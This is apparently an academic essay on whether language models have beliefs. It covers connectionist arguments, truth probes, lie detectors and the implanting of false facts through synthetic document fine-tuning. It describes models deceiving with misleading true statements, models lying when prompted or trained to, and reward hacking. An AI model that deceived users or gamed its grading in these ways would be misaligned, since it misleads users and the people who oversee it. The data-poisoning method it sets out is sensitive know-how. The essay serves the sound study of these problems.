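A system might compute its answers and still contain nothing that corresponds to one particular belief. To illustrate this possibility, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it sentences as strings of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature.

| Sentence | Animal | Feature | Correct answer |
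|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

The network's output is near 1 for "true" and near 0 for "false". Training on ten true sentences and six false ones continued until the network gave more than 0.9 for every true sentence and less than 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set, so it was doing more than looking up sixteen answers.

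If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights, and each one affects the calculation for several sentences. The first digit is 1 in all sixteen sentences, so changing a weight on that input changes the calculation for all of them. The third digit is 1 only in the five sentences about fish, so changing a weight on that input changes the calculation for those five.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first network in many places, and they could find no part of it that stood for the new sentence. In a card index, by contrast, adding a fact means adding one card and leaving the others unchanged.

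### The argument that there are no beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also affect reasoning separately. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

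There seems to be no such fact about the small network. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight carries information about many sentences, so, they argue, it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about cats played a part when it evaluated a sentence about dogs.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. A mistaken theory can still describe real things, as when Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about how the planets move. But Ramsey and colleagues compare beliefs to caloric, a fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. Nothing in the modern theory of heat is enough like a fluid to count as caloric, and they think nothing in such a network is enough like a belief to count as one. They did not claim that human memory does work this way, and said it was too early to tell.

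The philosopher Radu Bogdan resists the argument by denying that everyday psychology makes any claim about how the mind is built. Dennett could do the same, since he never expected two believers to have anything in common inside. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects that quantum physics has no place for tables and chairs either, yet nobody concludes that they don't exist. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to keep the idea of belief even if people had been wrong about most of its features. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by that standard, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would exist and be oxygen. They admit that deciding how much of an old idea has to survive is a "judgment call".

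The comparison between their two networks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences. The digits they chose also make it possible to add the new sentence separately. The ninth and tenth digits are 0 in all the original sentences and 1 in "Fish have eggs". An engineer could change only the eight weights on those two inputs in the first network, so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins". The network would then classify the new sentence as true. Its original sixteen answers would stay the same, because the changed weights are multiplied by 0 in those sentences.

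This edit shows that a network which spreads its information widely can still gain one sentence without disturbing the ones it has learned. It might also change the network's answer to "Dogs have eggs", and it doesn't show that the original sentences have separate places in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden system of separate states would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

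### Separate states in the activations

Some critics suggested looking at the activations. When the small network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own set of four values, so each has its own state.

Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than activations. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it, and a network can't hold thousands of activation patterns at once between questions. The critics could say that a lasting belief is the network's tendency to produce a certain pattern when given the sentence. This faces a stronger reply than the first, which is that all those tendencies depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another is not.

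These replies are less damaging to someone who, like Chalmers, distinguishes standing beliefs in the weights from active judgements in the activations, because the judgements don't need to last. Also, the small network had four numbers in all, while a language model has a separate list of numbers for each token at each layer, so it can carry many pieces of information at once. And it can learn that Henry's keys are in the refrigerator from a single line in its context, without retraining.

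Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look for representations in the activations. They argue from steering experiments, including some on grammatical number, that these representations have the causal powers Fodor required.

The same method could answer the question about Clouseau. Researchers would give a model both clues, ask whether the butler is lying, and then alter only the activations that carry the hotel clue. If the model no longer answers yes, it was relying on the hotel clue. If it still does, the train clue was enough. Experiments would have to establish, for each model and each kind of information, whether the activations that carry the two clues are separate enough for this test. A positive result would show separate active judgements, but the weights might still store the model's lasting knowledge without keeping each piece separate.

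### Agents that keep their memories in English

Some AI systems keep records outside the network. A language agent, for example, is a language model inside a larger program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as text. *AI Wellbeing* describes the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. The program adds each agent's experiences to a file in plain English. The model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

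Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such agents meet Fodor's conditions. A sentence in the file can be true or false, and it helps cause the agent's behaviour, which one can predict by reasoning from the file's contents. The agents also have an inner code, since "their language of thought is English!" They would also meet Ramsey and colleagues' requirement, because anyone can delete one line of the file without changing the rest.

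But a line in a file does nothing until the program puts it into the model's context, and even then the model may ignore it. Yetman similarly argues that a map of Toronto represents the streets for its owner if it guides the owner's route, but not if the owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk. If a sentence never affects the agent's behavior in a way that fits its meaning, it would fail Fodor's second or third condition, however clear it is to a human reader.

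A researcher could test this by editing the file. Suppose the file says the party starts at five, and the researcher changes the time to seven wherever it appears. If the sentence works as a belief, the agent should turn up at seven, tell its guests to come at seven and put off the cooking. If only its answer to "When is the party?" changes, the sentence works more like an entry in Block's table. If nothing changes, the sentence is just a record. The party in Smallville is good evidence that the written goal mattered, because the goal explains a long series of conversations, but running the same agent without the goal would be a more direct test.

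A single failure would not settle the matter. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a person can have believed for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep looking for them in the bedroom. An agent whose program fails to retrieve a line when it is needed resembles this absent-minded person. But if the line is in the context and the model keeps acting against it, the agent's behaviour is better evidence of what it believes than its file is.

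If someone types "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into an agent's file, the agent has that belief only if the model connects the sentence with everything else, as with Dennett's Tom. For instance, it would count the brother when listing its relatives and notice a conflict if the file also contained "I am an only child." A program that only counted the letters in the file would not have the belief. Whether the sentence works as a belief depends on the model's weights and activations, which are not in the file.

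## Looking for beliefs in a model's activations with truth probes

If a model believes that a bridge is closed, something in its activations might mark the sentence "The bridge is closed" as true. Researchers look for such marks with truth probes, which are meant to distinguish true sentences from false ones. If a mark also helped determine the model's output, it would be the kind of state the inner-cause reading requires.

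### How to train a truth probe

Researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last word or the full stop. Each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activations can't represent whether the whole sentence is true until its end.

One simple way to train the probe is to average the activations for the true sentences, average those for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The differences, d₁, d₂ and so on, become the probe's weights. For a new sentence with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, the probe computes

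score = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

and classifies the sentence as true if the score is above zero. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability. Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction, because moving the activations that way raises the score.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated an early experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes were small neural networks. They trained probes on sentences about all but one of several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on the remaining topic. The probes correctly classified between 69% and 97% of the new sentences as true or false.

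The probes then failed on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing, when the sentences were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

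To see how a probe can do worse than chance, suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the place names in the sentence are closely associated, as Paris and France are, and −2 otherwise.

| Sentence | Activations | Score after training on the first two | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1, 2 | 10 | 2 |
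| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1, −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1, −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1, 2 | 6 | −2 |

Training on the first two sentences gives the probe weights of 2 and 4, so it relies mainly on association and gets both negated sentences wrong. Training on all four gives it weights of 2 and 0, and it gets all four sentences right.

Other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. The probe may have learned to detect whether a sentence is widely believed or easy to check, rather than whether it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and calls a cow on a beach a camel.

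### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might be reading information that the model doesn't use, like the locust's signal of its wing position. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and keeps buying the wrong shares.

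Experiments on a model that learned Othello from lists of moves show how to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes on the model's activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the edited board, so it had been using that information.

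### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows when people can't supply the right answers themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe without telling it which sentences are true. It uses pairs, in which x+ answers a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with "yes" and x− answers it with "no". The probe gives each a probability of being true, and training reduces the average over all pairs of

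[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first part requires consistency. One answer must be right and the other wrong, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could meet this requirement by giving every sentence a probability of 0.5, so the second part requires confidence, meaning the lower of the two probabilities should be close to 0.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First part | Second part | Loss |
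|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the probe's output is not the model's degree of confidence. Training rewards an output of 0.99 over one of 0.6, whatever the model's confidence.

The method worked fairly well at first, averaging 71% accuracy, compared with 67% when Burns and colleagues asked the models directly. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce more wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80% to 71%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. This suggested that the model's activations still contained the right answer when its output was wrong.

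Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on plain sentences and their negations. The loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Accuracy couldn't fall below 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers count whichever gives the better result. At one layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.99 and sentences with one an average of 0.012. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both parts of the loss. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of each kind of sentence, but the correction failed in this experiment.

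No correction of that sort solves the underlying problem, which is that consistency can't distinguish what a model believes from what it has learned about other people's beliefs. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, even when the claim is "this sentence is true and most people believe it".

### Switching true and false

Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose the sentences in *The Geometry of Truth* with these failures in mind. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negations. Among the negated sentences, the model usually assigned lower probabilities to the true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, it ranked France as the most likely country. A probe that only measured how probable a sentence was would have failed on these negations.

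Marks and Tegmark then looked for the activations that affected the model's answer. They had a model label the statement that Chicago is in Canada as true or false. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time. Activations over the city's name moved the answer towards "true", probably because they encoded the city. So did activations just before the output, which encoded the word "true", and activations over the end of the statement, before the words that prompted the model for a label. Marks and Tegmark proposed that this last group encoded whether the model judged the statement true.

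Shifting a model's activations along a truth direction made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Probes trained in different ways were similarly accurate, but the directions found by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones had a greater effect on the model's answers. So two probes can classify statements equally well even when only one identifies a direction the model uses to answer.

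However, the model's only task was to label statements, and the same direction might have no effect when the model gives advice. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a broader test. A user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, the direction also affects its advice. Similar interventions can test for plans, such as a rhyme chosen in advance.

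### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. Attributing beliefs is meant to explain why the model does so well, and a state that was usually wrong couldn't explain that. The standard doesn't apply to disputed matters such as free will.

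Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent. If "The cup is to the right of the dog" scores high, so should "The dog is to the left of the cup", and "The cup is not to the right of the dog" should score low.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work across subjects. This requirement is partly practical, because a model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and then nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject.

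To use a state, the model must rely on it when choosing what to write. This is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on what the believer wants. For example, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

Evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller had opposite truth directions in a 13-billion-parameter model, but shared a direction in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Truth is Universal* explains the trouble with negation by distinguishing two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation, much like the two activations in the Paris example. A classifier based on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements.

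### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's states represent the world, which requires less than belief does. They draw five conditions from different philosophical theories: the states carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five but don't conclude that the models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable tendencies to act.

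Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that linked names for shades of red to numerical colour codes. The model could then work out codes for blues, so its colour concepts seemed to be related to one another much as the colours are. A truth direction in a model's activations would show a simple structure of this kind if it separated every sentence from its negation.

The selection condition concerns a model's training history. Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of toads, whose visual systems respond to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this response caught more flies, and on some theories that is why the response represents such things. Training similarly favours whatever lowers a model's prediction errors.

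*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could produce a truth direction. The researchers trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with true ones, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. Experiments on larger pre-trained models fitted the same pattern.

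If selection determines what a state represents, this result makes it harder to call the state a belief. The model benefited from distinguishing between kinds of text, so the direction might represent "this text is reliable" rather than "this is how things are". The two usually coincide in an encyclopedia, but not in a novel or a role-play.

### Recent probes

Many of the probes from 2025 and 2026 are lie detectors. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, so a good lie detector would have to be sensitive to beliefs.

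von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when they had to tell right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. A probe has an easier task if all the falsehoods come from the conspiracy theorist and all the truths from an ordinary assistant, because it can then succeed by detecting the character.

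Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that came from training. He tested prompted lies in 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. He tested trained lies in 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Every activation-based detector did much worse on the trained lies. A detector that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same kind of evidence to choose the models. He concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

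By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the best probes do well on accuracy for simple statements and poorly on uniformity. Detection rates don't measure use. In Cooney's result, the probes may have missed beliefs that the models had, or the written reasoning may have been a poor guide to those beliefs. A similar ambiguity arises when researchers use probes to check whether a model believes a fact they implanted through training.

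A truth probe can also miss deception even when it classifies statements correctly. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Suppose a model that knows a bridge is closed tells a driver that the bridge is the shortest way to the hospital. The statement is true, so a probe should classify it as true, even though the model is deceiving the driver by deliberately leaving out the closure.

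### A log of a system's thoughts

A truth probe tests one sentence at a time, and only for something like belief. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project, propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Its central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system, which would use facts about an AI's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to keep a running list of what the AI believes, wants, supposes and so on. Ideally, the list would also include the AI's reasons and the mechanism behind each attitude.

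In the bridge example, the log might record that the model believes the bridge is closed, wants the driver to arrive safely, and is considering the motorway. Producing these entries would require distinguishing a belief that the bridge is closed from a supposition that it is, which truth probes aren't designed to do. It would also require a theory of what makes a pattern of activations about this bridge rather than another, which may depend partly on the surroundings.

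The log would also have to include propositions that nobody had thought to test. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two methods that may help. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many recurring features without labelled examples. But a feature for bridges and a feature for closure can both be active without the model believing that the bridge is closed, since it could be reading a question about it. Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An oracle can answer in whole propositions, but it might fill gaps with plausible guesses, so researchers would have to check its answers by intervention.

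No log of a model's attitudes could be complete if Dennett is right that people have endless beliefs, such as that a particular animal doesn't wear an overcoat. Chalmers asks only for a log of as many attitudes as possible, and it could be limited mainly to active judgements, which are fewer. He points out that nobody has such a log for people either, beyond what others can infer from behaviour and occasionally from brain activity.

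### Beliefs that change with the role

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often can't tell which replies are lies, because a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, the model was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

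In another test, the prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent who had to tell the president whether a breach had occurred. Gemini's reply assured him that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if in a story. After such role-plays, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop. A probe that flagged the reassurance as a lie might therefore be wrong, because Gemini may only have been playing a character.

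These cases undermine the labels researchers use to train and test lie detectors. In the dataset used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. This label assumes the model's belief stayed the same when the instruction changed.

The inner-cause reading is compatible with beliefs that change between prompts, because activations change with the context too. If Gemini has one belief after one prompt and another after a different prompt, we can attribute them to different instances. Role-play is also a problem for the predictive reading. If one sentence in the prompt can change what a model says about itself, a belief attributed to it in one conversation predicts little about the next.

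### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that measures of a model's internal states are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not they believe it.

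A state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief, because a claim that someone only accepts, or plans around as if it were true, can also be accurate, fit with other claims and guide action. A belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes, while acceptance can depend on the stakes too. For example, a driver who isn't sure that a bridge is closed may still plan as if it were when arriving late at the hospital would be disastrous, but she might try the bridge on a leisurely Sunday drive. Her evidence is the same on both days, but she is less willing to take a risk on the way to the hospital.

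To tell the two apart in a model, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this and say designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. That is a good criticism of existing experiments, but it doesn't show that probes can't help. Researchers could vary the stakes and check whether the probe's score for "The bridge is closed" stayed the same when the model's advice changed.

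Friedman and Duede also draw on research into weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers may need to know what a model does in realistic conversations before they can tell which inner states are worth looking for.

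Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, also call for more behavioural tests of AI agents, but as a complement to work on internal states. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, a difference that anyone who looked only at the discount would miss.

Researchers who use truth probes may seem to concede the question to Dennett. They label lies by comparing a model's answers in different contexts. They judge accuracy by what the model ought to believe given its training, which is how Dennett says to work out a system's beliefs. They test whether the model uses a representation by looking for changes in its behaviour. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view outright, adding that an inner representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

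The concession is about evidence, however, while the inner-cause reading is about what makes an ascription true. People first calibrated thermometers with things they already knew were hot or cold, such as boiling water and ice, but that doesn't mean temperature consists of boiling and freezing. Friedman and Duede don't adopt Dennett's conclusion either. They recommend studying behaviour while largely setting aside whether models have mental states.

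A probe would need to correct people's impressions, as a calibrated thermometer does, to help with cases like that of the art critic Sam, whose praise for his son's paintings fits two explanations equally well. Suppose a model praises every poem a user shows it. Researchers could train a probe on conversations in which the model's opinion of a poem is clear, then use it on the conversations where the model only praises. If the probe found a low opinion in those conversations, and changing the state it detected changed the model's private notes on the poem, the researchers would have good evidence that the praise was insincere.

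This would work only if the same internal state represented the model's opinion both in the clear cases and when the model was flattering someone. Cooney's probes failed to make a similar transfer, from prompted lies to trained ones. For now, when a probe and a model's wider behaviour point to different beliefs, researchers have at least as much reason to doubt the probe as the behavioural evidence.

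## Facts implanted by training on invented documents

Researchers who test a truth probe usually have to guess what the model believes, but they can reduce the guesswork by trying to create a belief themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on 40,000 invented documents that gave the standard oven temperature for cakes as 450°F (230°C), when most recipes call for about 350°F (175°C). They then tested how deeply the model believed the false temperature.

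Training a model on invented documents lets researchers check the statement "the model believes that cakes bake at 450°F" in three ways. They know which documents they added, so they can compare the trained model with a copy that wasn't trained on them. They can also test whether the claim about cakes affects the model's behavior, and use probes to test whether its activations represent the claim as true.

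It also helps that the claim is false, because a probe that detects only what most people believe shouldn't mark it as true. But the model could have learned from the documents that professional bakers believe the claim, so such a probe might still mark it as true.

Knowing that a model was trained on invented documents doesn't establish whether it believes the claims in them. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to check whether such training worked, much as they would check for any other belief.

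### How researchers implant a fact

Researchers call the method synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first expands the claim to be implanted into a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. It then plans, writes and revises many kinds of documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. Researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, much as in pre-training. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

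The researchers also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each invented document with the same short marker. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in conversations about other things. Anthropic uses similar training as one step in aligning its Claude models, so the depth of the resulting beliefs matters in practice.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. In direct editing, an algorithm changes the weights that link two things, for example so that the model names Rome rather than Paris as the capital of France.

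They implanted 24 false facts, which they sorted into four kinds by plausibility.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |
| Event before the training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the event |
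| Subtle | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

### Using a fact and defending it

The first test was whether models used the facts in tasks that didn't mention them. For the cake fact, the researchers asked for a program to control a smart oven, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

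Both prompting and document training made models use most of the facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Direct editing mostly failed. In Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the trained models also gave answers that fitted the false facts, although all the invented documents were in English. The results for events after the training data ends are less informative, because the model often favoured the false version before it was trained on the invented documents.

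Prompting and document training gave very different results when researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly reported that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the trained model still answered that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for several turns, and trained models often defended it with details from the invented documents.

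Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts, including the cake fact, in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. For each kind of fact, the model switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Trained models often abandoned a false fact when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. They may still have believed it beforehand, since beliefs should respond to evidence. The original model was about as easily persuaded of the false facts when search results supported them, so the experiment mainly shows how much these models trust search results.

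A model might also pass such tests by pretending. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes a model instructed to pretend that honey spoils quickly. It scored 100% on four behavioural measures of belief from earlier work, and two further prompts meant to test its belief barely lowered the scores. Slocum and colleagues' pretending model, however, did badly when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also abandoned subtle facts and false reports of past events much more often than the trained models when a wrong answer could have hurt someone. Tests that give the model a reason to stop pretending are therefore better evidence of belief than direct questions.

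### What the activations add

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe trained on ordinary facts. After the models were trained on the invented documents, the probe classified most of the false facts as true and the corresponding true ones as false, though less often for egregious facts. The probe gave similar results for prompted models, even though those models often dropped the facts when challenged. One explanation is that the prompted instance believed the fact until it had a reason to doubt it. Another is that the probe can't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it.

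The researchers also ran a stricter test for any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 subjects on which it had received no special training. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Unlike the standard probe's training data, the data for these adversarial probes included implanted falsehoods labeled "false". The adversarial probes detected the subtle and egregious facts and two of the five false events from before the end of the model's training data, but none of the later events.

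A probe can detect such a difference even if the model believes the fact. The adversarial probes seemed to rely partly on whether a statement described something normal or surprising, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probes also responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios. This is more worrying because it suggests that the model might represent some implanted facts as suppositions.

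In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked more directly for signs of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared for other false facts but not for that one. This is consistent with the adversarial probes' results, because a model can represent an implanted fact unusually without marking it as false.

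*What happens when you train models on false facts* also measured whether claims related to the cake fact changed. The table gives a truth probe's average probabilities for two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Claims | 3 billion: before | After | 8 billion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implanted cake fact | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 20 related claims that it makes more likely | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
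| Negations of the related claims | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The change spread to the related claims in the smaller model, but in the larger one the probability of the cake fact rose sharply while those of the related claims barely changed. These results seem to conflict with the behaviour Slocum and colleagues observed, in which the cake fact affected programs and budgets. But their main model had 70 billion parameters, and without steering it is unclear whether the state the probe measures affects what a model writes about ovens.

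### Facts that a model repeats but does not use

The measures give the most conflicting results for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Neither "it believes the inverse cube law" nor "it believes the inverse square law" predicts both responses. It may be better to say that the model accepts the inverse cube law, in Bratman's sense, for the purpose of solving problems, but does not believe it.

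*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes almost the opposite problem. The researchers trained models on documents about which features of code various authorities preferred or rewarded. In early experiments, the models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked directly, but often showed no sign of it in later tasks. This result is hard to interpret because a model could believe that someone prefers a certain kind of code without wanting to please them.

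Suppose a model answers "450°F" when asked for the standard temperature for baking cakes, but writes 350°F in every recipe. On the predictive reading, "it believes that cakes bake at 450°F" is a poor description of the model, because it leads us to expect 450°F in the recipes too. "It answers 450°F when asked" would predict the model's behaviour better.

On the training-history reading, saying that the model believes the 450°F claim means that it trained on documents giving that temperature. But this would be equally true of a model that used 450°F in its recipes, so the reading has to describe the training more precisely. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents could matter. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse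 on indirect tasks.

On the inner-cause reading, whether the model believes the implanted fact depends on why its recipes don't reflect it. If the relevant state can produce only the answer to a direct question, it works like an entry in Block's table and is not a belief. If the state could also guide the recipes but isn't activated when the model writes them, the model is more like someone who knows the keys are in the refrigerator but looks in the bedroom. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask the model for the temperature just before asking for a recipe. They would also need to put the same answer into the context of a model that wasn't trained on the invented documents, because reading the answer might be enough to change the recipe.

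*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that a belief can survive challenges and still have less effect than intended. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets good grades by exploiting flaws in the grading. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in other ways too. To try to break this link, the researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking favourably. The model then described reward hacking in positive terms, even under adversarial questioning, but the training failed to prevent the wider misbehaviour. The researchers warn that tests of what a model says can fail to show whether the underlying associations have changed.

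### Whether the documents predict how far a fact spreads

Slocum and colleagues used the same method for all 24 facts and got very different results, which suggests that the documents alone don't determine how well a fact is implanted. To find out why the results differed, they gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation among facts on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of the facts' plausibility predicted the results less well.

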